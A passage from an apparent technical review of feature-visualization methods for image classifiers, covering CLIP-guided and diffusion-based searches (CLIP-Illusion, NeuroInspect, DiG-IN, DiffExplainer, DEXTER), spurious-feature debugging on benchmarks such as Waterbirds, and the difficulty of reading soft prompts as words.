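With ε = 0.1, the search ranks B above A, although B excites the unit less. With ε = 1, it ranks A higher. The two images tie at ε = 0.2, so a fairly small change in ε can change which image a person sees. Ju and colleagues used ε = 0.1 when they compared values of γ. They also compared different numbers of steps, but they published no comparison of ε values.

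The rest of the method is close to the standard one. Before each step, the software rotates the image by up to 15 degrees, shifts it by up to 15 per cent of its size and rescales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2. Gaussian smoothing reduces fine noise. The search typically takes a few hundred steps, with a step size that shrinks gradually from 0.009. On one graphics processor, 300 steps took about 12 seconds and 650 steps about 26.

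### Choosing the classes and covering the rest

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, far too many to draw for every unit, so CLIP-Illusion takes those with the largest decision-layer weights β_{c,n}. This makes sense for debugging, since these are the predictions that the unit influences most. But a unit can also respond strongly to things that barely affect any class score, and choosing classes by weight would miss those.

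After the search, the software masks the regions of the image where the unit's activation is low. It locates these regions on the channel's grid of activations, which is coarse. In ResNet-18, the classifier that Ju and colleagues used for most of their pictures, the grid has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Masking can remove a separate object that CLIP added in a corner, but it can't correct the appearance of the part that excites the unit. If a unit responds to any round hole and the class is "saltshaker", the holes that remain visible will look like those of a saltshaker.

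Unit 0 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 is the main example in the paper. Its top-activating photographs show several unrelated kinds of content, and its plain visualization mixes them. Ju and colleagues generated pictures for the 25 classes with the largest weights and sorted a selection into three groups:

- Long diagonal lines appeared in the pictures for fireboat, fountain, suspension bridge and steel arch bridge.
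- Animal faces appeared for two breeds of small dog, the orangutan and the three-toed sloth.
- Groups of round holes appeared for manhole cover, microphone, saltshaker and thimble.

The method works best for the last group. Someone who saw only the photographs might not guess what a manhole cover and a thimble have in common, but the pictures draw attention to the shared pattern. They also bring out the diagonal line shared by the jet of a fireboat and the cables of a bridge. However, the agreement between the pictures and the photographs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ju and colleagues chose these 12 pictures for matching the content of the top-activating photographs. The other 13 classes might have fitted the three groups or suggested a fourth.

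The pictures for unit 3 included spiders, which Ju and colleagues couldn't find among the top-activating photographs. The unit may still respond to spiders, since a handful of photographs can easily miss part of what excites a unit. Alternatively, CLIP's guidance may have added them because the class name mentioned a spider. Measuring the unit's response to the hundreds of spider photographs in ImageNet could show which explanation is right, but Ju and colleagues report no such test.

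They tested the parts of the loss by removing them. With the activation alone, the pictures mixed several kinds of content. Adding the class logit separated these but left the pictures hard to read, and adding CLIP made the objects recognizable. Participants in a small rater study also chose the full version most often. None of these comparisons removes the unit and keeps CLIP, which would have shown what images CLIP guidance produces for "saltshaker" without unit 0.

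### How strongly the pictures excite the units

A guided picture could look convincing while hardly exciting its unit. Ju and colleagues checked for this in every unit of ResNet-18's penultimate layer. The three photographs in ImageNet's validation set that excited each unit most had a mean activation of 25.21. CLIP-Illusion reached 30.58 after 300 steps and 36.13 after 650, which is 43 per cent above the photographs. The activation was still rising when the search ended, and the pictures had become more detailed.

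So on average, images made with CLIP's guidance still excite the unit. But the comparison has no unguided baseline, so it doesn't show how much activation is lost in exchange for a readable picture. A plain visualization of the same units might have reached 40 or 400. A high activation also doesn't show which part of an image produces it, and some of the 36.13 could come from fine noise even with CLIP in the objective.

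### Finding the units behind a mistake

CLIP-Illusion was built for debugging, where a wrong visualization would have practical consequences. A classifier may have learned a spurious feature, which is content that raises a class score without being part of the class. Ju and colleagues give the example of fireboats, which are often spraying water in photographs. A network that relies on the spray can miss a fireboat that isn't spraying, or classify any picture of a water jet as a fireboat.

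NeuroInspect begins with images that the classifier gets wrong. For each of them, it looks for the smallest change to the penultimate activations z(x) that would produce the correct class y:

min over ω of −log p(y | z(x) + ω) + 0.1‖ω‖₁ + 0.01‖ω‖₂

The vector ω contains one adjustment per unit. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class, and the penalties keep the adjustments few and small. A positive adjustment means the unit responded too weakly for the correct answer, and a negative one means it responded too strongly. The software records the five highest-ranking units for each mistake and counts how often each unit appears across all mistakes. A person looks at the CLIP-Illusion pictures of the most frequent units and decides which show content that does not belong to the class.

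The software can then reduce the influence of the chosen units by retraining the decision layer on the original data with an extra penalty:

L_edit = −log p(y | x) + λ|p_c/p′_c − o|

Here p_c is the probability of class c, and p′_c is the same probability with the unit's activation set to zero. If o is 1, the penalty pushes the unit towards having no effect on that class. Ju and colleagues penalize this ratio instead of the weight itself because a unit with the same large weight for every class doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on differences between class scores.

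The most persuasive result came from Flowers102, a collection of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. For its worst class, sweet pea, the generated images showed that unit 1480 responded to something like a watermark, and photographs of sweet peas in the collection do carry one. The prompt named the flower but did not mention a watermark, so the watermark probably did not come from the guide. MILAN, an existing method that describes units in words, gave only abstract labels for the units in this experiment.

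Ju and colleagues then chose three units for that class and edited the decision layer. Accuracy on the class rose from 33.33 to 58.33 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 84.66 to 84.26. Both class figures are multiples of one twelfth, so the test may have used as few as 12 images, with 7 correct instead of 4. The same procedure on Food101, which has 250 test images per class, raised the worst class from 43.2 to 58.0 per cent. Giving that class more weight in training, without using any visualizations, raised it to 53.6 and also slightly raised average accuracy.

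### Spurious features planted on purpose

Nobody knew beforehand which spurious features the network had learned from Flowers102, so Ju and colleagues also trained classifiers on images of five kinds of animal. Every training image of one class contained an extra object or setting, such as a chair beside every dog. They tested these classifiers on images of that class without it. For comparison, they edited the same units with a simpler penalty on each unit's contribution to that class.

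A separate method explains mistakes using a fixed list of concepts. Its score is how often the planted item ranked among the top three reasons for a mistake. Figures below are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

| Class and planted item | Accuracy before | Change, simpler penalty | Change, NeuroInspect | Item among top three reasons, before | Change, NeuroInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
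| Dog, chair | 49.4 | −2.7 | +12.4 | 81.7 | −78.0 |
| Cat, book | 67.6 | −4.1 | +2.7 | 93.5 | −53.0 |
| Bird, sand | 58.5 | −6.5 | +19.3 | 94.4 | −5.1 |
| Dog, water | 39.2 | +4.7 | +3.2 | 85.0 | −43.3 |
| Cat, keyboard | 54.5 | +7.7 | +23.3 | 38.3 | −30.3 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases with the NeuroInspect penalty and in only two with the simpler one, so the form of the penalty matters. The chair almost disappeared from the reasons for mistakes about dogs. For birds, accuracy rose by 19 points, yet sand still ranked among the top three reasons for about 89 per cent of the mistakes. Either the concept-based measure is unreliable in this case, or the edit improved the classifier mostly in some way other than reducing its reliance on sand.

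These experiments also don't show how much the pictures contributed. The units are ranked without any pictures. A fair test would apply the same penalty to units that people had picked from plain visualizations or top-activating photographs, and to units drawn at random from the ranking. Without those comparisons, the gains are evidence for the whole procedure, but how much CLIP contributed to them is unknown.

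### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a standard benchmark for spurious features. Its images show water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land, and in the training set the background matches the bird 95 per cent of the time. A network can therefore classify most training images correctly from the background alone. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

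Ju and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 normally, looked at pictures of 30 of the 2,048 units in its penultimate layer, and picked six that seemed to show water or forest. They edited these units for both classes and compared the result with two methods that retrain the network. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to images the network misclassified after a first round of training. DISC mixes images from an outside collection of concepts into the training images.

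| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.73% | 66.04% |
| NeuroInspect edit | 91.35% | 68.38% |
| NeuroInspect edit, selected checkpoint | 90.65% | 72.43% |
| JTT | 86.76% | 71.50% |
| DISC | 89.78% | 83.64% |

The edit alone raised worst-group accuracy by 2.3 points. A further 4 points came from checkpoint selection, which means keeping the saved version of the network with the highest accuracy on its weaker class. Such selection can also help an unedited network, and *NeuroInspect* reports no results for an ordinary network chosen the same way, so only a small part of the gain can be credited to the six units. DISC did far better, though it needed the outside images and lost about two points of average accuracy.

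Changes to the decision layer can bring much larger gains than the modest one from the six units. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes discarding that layer and training a new one on a small set in which all four combinations are equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Ordinary training had already produced good bird features, since the same kind of network reached close to 94 per cent in its worst group when the backgrounds were removed. The method requires the background of each image in the small set to be labelled and NeuroInspect does not, so the two are not directly comparable.

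The comparison with JTT also needs care, because the 2022 paper lists 86.7 per cent for JTT on this benchmark, 15 points more than Ju and colleagues obtained. Their ordinary network was also weaker than that paper's, so the training conditions evidently differed. More recent results with a ResNet-50 remain near 92 per cent, for example in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90 per cent even when every training bird has the matching background, but its method starts from CLIP or a similar model.

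A high score does not prove that a network has stopped using the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced the large gain, from 72.86 to 92.55 per cent, but questioned whether retraining removes all the unwanted features from the network's decision process. Visualizations could help, because a person could look for water in the pictures of the units that still influence the decision.

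With CLIP-Illusion, though, water is expected, because the prompt names a water bird and CLIP learned from photographs in which such birds mostly swim or stand near water. CLIP's guidance may well add water even for a unit that responds only to the bird. Masking helps if the unit is inactive in the watery parts, but the grid is coarse and the bird usually touches the water. The watermark on the sweet peas was a much easier case, since the flower's name doesn't suggest a watermark.

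Ju and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to automate the choice of units. They devised a score that compares a unit's picture, both masked and unmasked, to the typical features of the class in the validation photographs. The score picked the same units as people did on the flower and food classifiers. It failed on Waterbirds because the validation photographs also show water birds mostly on water, so the score counted the water as part of the bird.

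## Searching for a neuron's preferred image inside a text-to-image model

Another group of methods drops CLIP-Illusion's reward for matching the class name. Instead, a text-to-image model generates the image, and the search adjusts the model's inputs until the image activates the unit. CLIP's text encoder still produces some of these inputs, but the objective doesn't compare the image with any text.

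### How latent diffusion makes an image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the type of generator that these methods use. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. The generator works on a compressed version of the image, a small grid of numbers z called the latent. An encoder E turns an image into z, and a decoder D turns z back into pixels with little visible loss. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384.

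For training, the software takes the latent z₀ of a real image and adds random noise:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is a grid of standard normal random numbers. The number α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 1 to T, so z_T is almost pure noise. A denoising network receives z_t, the step number t and the image's caption, and learns to predict ε.

To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. A common sampler, DDIM, repeats this step:

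z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂, with ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

Here ε̂ is the noise the network predicts, and ẑ₀ is the clean latent that this prediction implies. Each step computes ẑ₀ and then adds back slightly less noise than before. After a few dozen steps, the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. DDIM adds no new randomness, so the same inputs always give the same image.

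The prompt enters at every step. CLIP's text encoder turns it into a matrix C, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network compare each position in the latent with each of these vectors and mix in information from those that fit best. The word "beach" can therefore affect the lower part of an image while "dog" affects the middle. To strengthen the text's influence, the sampler makes a second prediction with the encoding ∅ of an empty text, called the null-text embedding, and enlarges the difference:

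ε̂ = ε(z_t, t, C) + w · [ε(z_t, t, C) − ε(z_t, t, ∅)]

The guidance strength w is typically well above zero.

### Optimizing the inputs of every denoising step

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, treat the whole sampling process as one function and search over everything that goes into it:

max over z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T of a( D( z₀(z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T) ) )

Here z₀(…) is the latent at the end of sampling, and a is the unit's activation. Each denoising step has its own copy of the text matrix and the null-text embedding. All copies of the text start from the same prompt, but the search can change each one separately. With 20 denoising steps, this gives more than two million adjustable numbers, about three times the number of pixel values in the image. The images look natural because the generator turns most settings of these numbers into something like a photograph, not because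 the search has few numbers to adjust.

The gradient runs backwards from the unit through the target network, the decoder and all the denoising steps to the starting latent. Collecting the terms of a DDIM step shows why it survives such a long path:

z_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1}/α_t) · z_t + κ_t · ε̂

where κ_t is a fixed number for each step. The first term passes the gradient straight from one step to the one before it. The second sends it through the denoising network, which is where C_t and ∅_t receive their derivatives. Storing every intermediate result would take more memory than a graphics card has, so the software keeps some of them and recomputes the others on the way back. The gradients are still exact, but each step takes longer.

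This search could still find adversarial noise, although Augustin and colleagues report that the generator mostly prevents it. As a further safeguard, they average the objective over 16 random crops of the image, each with a little added noise. In one example, they computed the gradient for changing a classifier's prediction from house finch to goldfinch. The gradient was scattered over the whole photograph without the crops but concentrated on the bird with them.

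Every candidate in this search is an image that the generator can make, but that doesn't guarantee that the image is typical of the generator's output or fits the prompt. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) optimized only the noise, for goals such as brightness. They gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck", and after 50 steps the duck was white. They trace this to noise that random sampling would almost never produce, such as a grid close to all zeros. All zeros is the peak of the noise distribution but is unlike its typical samples, and the same kind of gap makes plain activation maximization unreliable. The denoising network learned from typical noise, so its predictions can be badly wrong for anything else.

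A penalty on improbable noise kept the images closer to their prompts. However, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *MIRA* that such penalties are not enough, because tiny changes in the noise can produce very different images. When they used an optimizer with this kind of penalty to make images darker, some came out almost completely black. Their method instead penalizes changes in the distribution of the images.

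In feature visualization, the image doesn't have to obey a prompt, so a duck that changes colour isn't a failure. The main risk is that the generator gets inputs unlike any it was trained on. DiG-IN probably avoids this for the starting latent. In a related experiment, which searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, the search took 15 steps of size 0.00025, so latent values with a typical size of 1 could move by only a few thousandths. But the step size for the text vectors was a hundred times larger, and the objective has no term that keeps them close to the encoding of any real text.

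### Four units that respond to water

With so few steps, the result depends heavily on the starting prompt, which DiG-IN chooses automatically. CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, lists the most important objects in the five training images that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then draws eight pictures of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name. DiG-IN builds the starting prompt from the object whose pictures have the highest average activation. The search therefore still relies on top-activating images, and it is less likely to find content that appears in none of those five.

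Augustin and colleagues applied this to the last layer before the class scores in a large ImageNet classifier. Four of its units respond to some kind of water. The optimized pictures show a different kind for each unit, and each picture strongly excites only the unit it was made for. For at least two of these units, the best starting object was "water", but pictures of water generated without optimization hardly excited them. After optimization, the activation was higher than for the best training photographs.

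This is good evidence that the differences between the pictures come from the units, because the guide started from the same word in more than one case. Testing each picture on the other three units also rules out the possibility that any picture of water would activate them. But the evidence covers only a few examples chosen by the researchers. They found similar distinctions among units for red sand (one responds to piles, another to larger chunks) and units for leaves (from yellow leaves on the ground to green ones in bushes). DiG-IN shows one kind of content per unit and does not aim to list every kind, so a polysemantic unit can appear to have a single meaning.

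### Raising and lowering a unit in a real photograph

DiG-IN can also start from a photograph and produce two altered versions, one that excites the unit more and one that excites it less. Augustin and colleagues call these versions "neuron counterfactuals".

The software first has to find inputs that make the generator reproduce the photograph. It encodes the photograph and runs the denoising steps in reverse to obtain a starting latent. As *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) explains, strong text guidance then makes the forward path drift away from the reversed one. A technique called null-text inversion corrects the drift by adjusting the null-text embedding at each step. The search then continues from there with the objective

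±a(x) − w₁‖S_z ⊙ (z₀ − E(x̂))‖² − w₂‖S ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²

Here x̂ is the original photograph and x is the new image. The mask S is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, and S_z is the same mask resized to match the latent. The plus sign raises the activation and the minus sign lowers it. The penalties keep the object as it was but let the background change.

Augustin and colleagues tested units that Singla and Feizi had marked as spurious in Salient ImageNet, a collection of human judgements about the units of a ResNet-50. One unit contributes to the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab barely changed. Changing the activation of a unit for "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The classifier's confidence in the class changed dramatically with the activation. Singla and Feizi's own method, which optimizes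 pixels, had reached higher activations, but its images consisted mostly of artificial patterns and usually lowered the confidence.

A pair of counterfactuals is stronger evidence than a single picture because both versions share the same photograph, caption and generator, and only the sign of the activation differs. If sand appears in one and disappears from the other, the unit must be related to sand, even if the sand's appearance comes from the generator.

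In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues started with photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and maximized a direction in the penultimate layer that raises the score of "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and this was enough to change the classifier's answer to "great white shark", even though the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

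They also measured the share of the unit's response to the counterfactuals that comes from outside the object (last column). They used a heat map to show how much each region of an image contributes to the unit's activation, and a segmentation model to outline the object.

| Class | Unit | Salient ImageNet label | Share outside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | 565 | spurious | 0.82 |
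| Fiddler crab | 870 | spurious | 0.86 |
| Great white shark | 1697 | spurious | 0.77 |
| American alligator | 341 | spurious | 0.83 |
| Prairie chicken | 1297 | core | 0.44 |
| Fiddler crab | 952 | core | 0.50 |
| Koala | 1571 | core | 0.33 |
| Leonberg | 1065 | core | 0.31 |

The two groups don't overlap. Augustin and colleagues point out that the penalty on the object pushes all changes into the background, which raises the share for core units too. Since the penalty was the same for both groups, it can't easily explain the gap between them. But the test covered only eight units, and it left out images in which the object had disappeared or filled the whole picture.

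*DiG-IN* reports other ways the method can fail. If the segmentation is wrong, the penalty protects the wrong part of the photograph. Twenty steps are sometimes too few to both raise the activation and preserve the image's structure. The method also reproduces Stable Diffusion's typical flaws, such as the malformed hands and feet in one unit's pictures.

### One prompt for many images

A DiG-IN picture belongs to one particular starting latent. Pennisi and colleagues designed DiffExplainer to find a prompt that excites the unit whatever the starting noise:

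t* = argmax_t E_z [ a( G(z, τ(t)) ) ]

G stands for the denoising steps and the decoder together, τ is CLIP's text encoder, and E_z is the average over random starting noise z. The search changes only t, a soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors given to the text encoder in place of words. The shortest soft prompt has one adjustable vector between the start-of-text and end-of-text markers. Fixed words can precede the adjustable part. With "a texture of" in front, for example, the pictures show which textures raise a class score. Other versions of the search, including *DEXTER* (2025), restrict the prompt to real words.

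DiffExplainer draws new noise z at each step, because with a fixed z the soft prompt could learn to produce an image that excites the neuron only from that particular noise. Such a prompt loses its advantage at the next draw, just as fine noise in an image does under random shifts. The finished prompt can produce any number of images, so a person can see which content recurs.

Sending gradients through a long sampling process each time an image is generated would be slow, so DiffExplainer uses a faster type of generator. It comes from *Latent Consistency Models* (2023), which describes how to distil Stable Diffusion into a model that needs only two to four sampling steps. Pennisi and colleagues used fewer than ten steps for DiffExplainer.

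For class outputs, they minimize −log p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. When applied to CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the method often left out the object. It produced flowers for "bee", the flag of the United States for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". The generator of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues draws bees for the same "bee" output. Pennisi and colleagues argue that this older generator can only reproduce its training data and so hides such biases. That is too strong, since it also drew cut-up and miscoloured objects that were not in its training data, but it may well favour a whole bee over a flower without one.

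The flowers show that this classifier can label an image "bee" when it contains no bee, but not that it scores flowers higher than bees. ImageNet has very few flower classes, so "bee" may be the best available label for most flowers, and an objective based on probability rewards that. To settle the question, one could generate images of bees and flowers from ordinary prompts and compare their "bee" scores. Pennisi and colleagues compare the methods' images only by eye here. They also report that the result depends on the random seed and that the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images, so a single run that ends in flowers may have found one of several optima.

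### Core and spurious units in 90 classes

Pennisi and colleagues tested more systematically whether their images can separate core units from spurious ones. Salient ImageNet provides human labels for the five most important penultimate units of each class in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They chose 90 classes, 15 for each possible number of spurious units from zero to five. For each unit k of a class c, DiffExplainer maximized

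E_z [ a_k + log p_c ]

A penultimate unit usually contributes to several classes, so without the class term the picture might show an object from another class. Unlike the class logit in CLIP-Illusion, this term has little effect once the classifier is nearly certain of the class, because log p_c can't exceed zero.

The software then generated ten images per unit. A segmentation model, given the class name, marked the pixels showing that class. A unit counted as core if the average share of marked pixels reached a threshold, and as spurious otherwise. For "marmot", the two units that people had labelled spurious produced pictures of rocks, and the three core units produced pictures of marmots.

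Agreement with the human labels was above 80 per cent for animate classes whose five units were all core or all spurious, and it was also high for the corresponding inanimate classes. It dropped to about 50 per cent for classes with both core and spurious units.

Random guessing would also agree with half of the labels, so judging by the labels, the procedure didn't distinguish core from spurious units in the mixed classes. It could reach high agreement in the other classes without making this distinction. When all five units of a class have the same label, the procedure only has to recognize whether the classifier relies on the object or on its surroundings. The test therefore supports using DiffExplainer to detect biased classes, but not to find the units responsible.

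Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, which came from heat maps over individual photographs and could be wrong where several things appear together. That may be part of the reason, but the measure also has a weakness because it counts pixels. A unit that responds to bees might produce a small bee on a large flower, and the procedure would then classify the unit as spurious.

### What each search can and cannot express

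DiG-IN can change an image's layout because it adjusts the starting latent and the inputs of each step. It can also generate a more specific kind of water than the word "water" describes. DiffExplainer's soft prompt is better suited to general content and gives little control over position and direction, because the layout comes from the noise.

This limitation is serious for units that respond to the direction of an edge. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes the problem in experiments on neurons in the monkey visual system, where a language model wrote prompts and a text-to-image model drew the test images. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular angle, but the generator cannot produce that angle on request, so the researchers had to rotate every generated image through a full circle to find it. Early layers of classifiers contain similar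 edge detectors, so a prompt alone will probably explain them badly.

Neither search can show content that the generator cannot draw. If a classifier relied on faint traces of image compression, optimizing pixels might reveal them, but a diffusion model would tend to remove them as noise. A class name in the prompt can also produce the wrong subject. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a photograph of another dog into a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, the edited prompt they started from produced a human. Optimization restored the background but never produced the dog, probably because the text vectors started too far from any that would have described it.

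Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, note that gradient-based optimization through a diffusion model also takes a lot of memory, which often restricts researchers to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their method, a language model proposes phrases, a newer generator draws five images of each, and the unit's average activation on those images guides the next proposal. This requires no gradients or access to the network's weights, and the images look cleaner. But the search can only reach content that a phrase describes, so it misses finer distinctions that optimized vectors can make.

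### Features inside the generator itself

Researchers can use the same techniques to explain the generator itself. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* visualizes features in a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network. It uses a method called latent visualization by optimization to compare raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

A feature in a denoising network may do different things early and late in the process. The method therefore counts how often each feature is among the 20 strongest at each of the model's 1,000 noise levels, and studies it separately at up to three peaks. At a given peak t, the search changes a clean latent z for 100 steps. The software can add fresh noise to z each time, in the proportion that the network expects at that level:

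z_noise = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

This helped some features and harmed others, so the researchers tried both settings and kept the better picture. Each gradient passes through the denoising network only once and skips the decoder, which made optimization about ten times faster. A penalty discourages latent values above 3 or below −3, where the decoder produces overexposed images.

The starting image comes from steering. While the model generates a picture, the software adds the feature's direction d to the layer's activity F:

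F ← F + λ·d

with λ proportional to the highest activation of the feature on the training images. The resulting picture shows what the model draws when the feature is unusually strong, which is an effect of the feature and not a cause of its activation. Optimization then searches for the cause. When it began from random noise instead, all of the tested channels and dictionary features ended in noise.

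The steered image already depends on the feature, so some of the final content could come from that image, but this seems not to have happened in the clearest example. One dictionary feature produced colourful strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every peak and with different seeds, although the steered images had no such diagonals. The training images that excite the feature share no object or texture, only a composition along the same diagonal, so someone looking at them alone could easily have missed the connection. The strongest visualization reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use.

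Another dictionary feature produced human figures at two of its three peaks and plain images resembling the steered starting point at the third. The picture for a raw channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The search had raised the channel's activation to 14.3, far above the normal range of 3 to 5, but the picture was still unreadable.

The researchers chose the settings by eye on the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 dictionary features of one layer, and these choices can affect the interpretation. One feature's visualization looked like a muddy crowd with weak regularization, but showed cables with stronger random shifts, rotations and rescaling. Cables also appear in the training images that activate this feature, which supports the second picture, but the visualizations alone would not have shown which to trust.

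## Getting a description in words along with the image

Someone looking at a picture made with DiffExplainer still has to decide what it shows and put that into words. The prompt produced by the search can't be read as a description, because it is a soft prompt, which isn't text. Other methods restrict the search to real words, or leave language out of the search and look for words separately.

### Why nobody can read a soft prompt

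A text encoder first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. CLIP's table has 49,408 entries. A soft prompt's vectors don't come from this table and can lie anywhere between or beyond its entries. The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into words is to find the table entry nearest to each of its vectors.

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduces CoOp, a method that puts learned vectors in front of the class names given to CLIP's text encoder so that CLIP classifies photographs more accurately. The paper tries to interpret these vectors by finding the words nearest to them. For food photographs, one of the 16 vectors was nearest to "enjoyed", and for pets the nearest words included "fluffy" and "paw", but the 16 words made little sense when read in order. When training started from the vectors for "a photo of a", the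 nearest words were mostly unchanged at the end, yet average accuracy over 11 datasets was 72.65 per cent, the same as from a random start. Single vectors can be more informative in language models. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that the five words nearest to a learned vector usually have related meanings, although the full sequences were hardly interpretable there either.

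Nearest words can also be completely misleading, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed. They trained soft prompts for five text classification tasks with the language model GPT-2 and added a penalty that pulled each prompt towards a text of their choice:

min over p of ℓ(p) + γ‖p − E(text)‖² / L

Here ℓ(p) is the error on the task, E(text) contains the table's vectors for the chosen text, L is the number of vectors, and γ was 0.01. The 62 texts were instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words had an overlap score of at least 94 per cent with the chosen text, while accuracy fell by no more than 2 per cent. A prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative can therefore read like an instruction to reverse their sentiment, or like computer code.

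Ordinary training doesn't optimize for such prompts, so the experiment shows only that they are possible. It also worked poorly for texts of four tokens, which are longer than DiffExplainer's shortest prompt, a single adjustable vector. But a person who sees only the nearest words can't tell a meaningful reading from an arbitrary one.

More elaborate translations have not solved the problem. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, ignore the input vectors and break down the text encoder's output z into a weighted sum of common words:

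min over w ≥ 0 of ½‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The columns of C are the embeddings of 10,000 words, and the last term keeps most of the weights w at zero. For prompts trained with CoOp, the sum came close to the original (a cosine of 0.98), but it needed about 450 words. On average, 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights before training were still in the top ten afterwards. For satellite photographs of annual crop land, "farmland" and "crops" fell below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. Training had still raised accuracy on that dataset by 60 percentage points. Kamiya and colleagues warn that instability in the method may explain some of these changes, because words with similar embeddings can replace one another in the sum.

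*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) describes a language model trained to turn soft prompts into sentences. When used as prompts, these sentences kept on average 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance. The training required hundreds or thousands of soft prompts for tasks with known descriptions. Nobody has correct descriptions for the hidden units of a classifier, so it would be difficult to train a similar translator for them.

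### Searching among real words

The alternative is a hard prompt, which contains only vocabulary entries. It isn't enough to run an ordinary search and round the result to the nearest words, because this usually ruins the prompt. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, round at every step instead:

P′ = nearest(P), then P ← P − η · ∇L(P′)

The software computes the loss L and its gradient for the rounded prompt P′, so it evaluates only real tokens. But it applies the gradient to the unrounded vectors P, where small changes accumulate until a vector rounds to a different token.

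Wen and colleagues used this method to find eight-token captions that matched a given image in CLIP, then gave them to Stable Diffusion. For pictures from the web, the generated images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.70 to the originals. Soft prompts of the same length reached only 0.41, even though CLIP and the generator used the same text encoder. The soft prompts had probably adapted to details of CLIP's similarity score that are irrelevant to image generation. So a restricted vocabulary can also serve as a prior, but it doesn't guarantee readable text. The caption for a picture of a campfire under the night sky contained "milkyway" and "campfire" among meaningless fragments.

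### How DEXTER fills in the blanks

In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues use a language model to keep the prompt readable. The prompt is a sentence with blanks, "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", followed by three more blanks joined by "and". BERT, a 2018 language model trained to guess missing words, fills them in. On its own, BERT would fill in words common in such sentences, so DEXTER changes its guesses by putting a learned prefix p in front of the sentence. The search adjusts only this prefix, a single vector of 768 numbers. In a test on eight classes, longer prefixes made the search less stable.

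For each blank, BERT returns a score l_j for each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. Taking the entry with the highest score would produce a word but no useful gradient, since a tiny change in p usually leaves the winner the same. The Gumbel-softmax gets around this by adding a random number g_j to each score:

s_j = exp((l_j + g_j)/τ) / Σₖ exp((lₖ + gₖ)/τ), with g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Each u_j is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ is 1. In the forward pass, the software picks the entry with the largest s_j and sets the vector o to 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere. In the backward pass, it computes derivatives as if it had used the smooth values s_j. These derivatives are approximate, but they indicate which words should become more likely. The noise also makes the software pick each word with exactly its probability under BERT, so the search sometimes tries less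 likely words.

BERT and CLIP have different vocabularies, so a matrix M translates between them, with one row for each BERT entry and one column for each CLIP entry. Each row has a single 1 in the column of the same word, or only zeros if CLIP has no such entry. The product oM then selects the word's vector from CLIP's embedding table. A word missing from CLIP's vocabulary gives a zero vector, which makes the prompt worse, so the search ends up avoiding such words.

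CLIP's text encoder encodes the completed sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it in four denoising steps, and the target network processes the image. The loss L_act is −a for a hidden unit with activation a, and −log p_c for a class output. Its gradient passes back through the target network, the generator, the text encoder, the matrix and BERT to the prefix.

In early experiments, so little of the gradient survived this journey that the search slowed down or failed to converge. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss with a much shorter path. For each blank i, the software remembers the word y_i whose images have had the lowest average loss so far. This word is a running pseudo-label, a provisional correct answer that changes whenever another word does better. The full loss rewards BERT for predicting it:

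L = L_act − Σᵢ log qᵢ(yᵢ)

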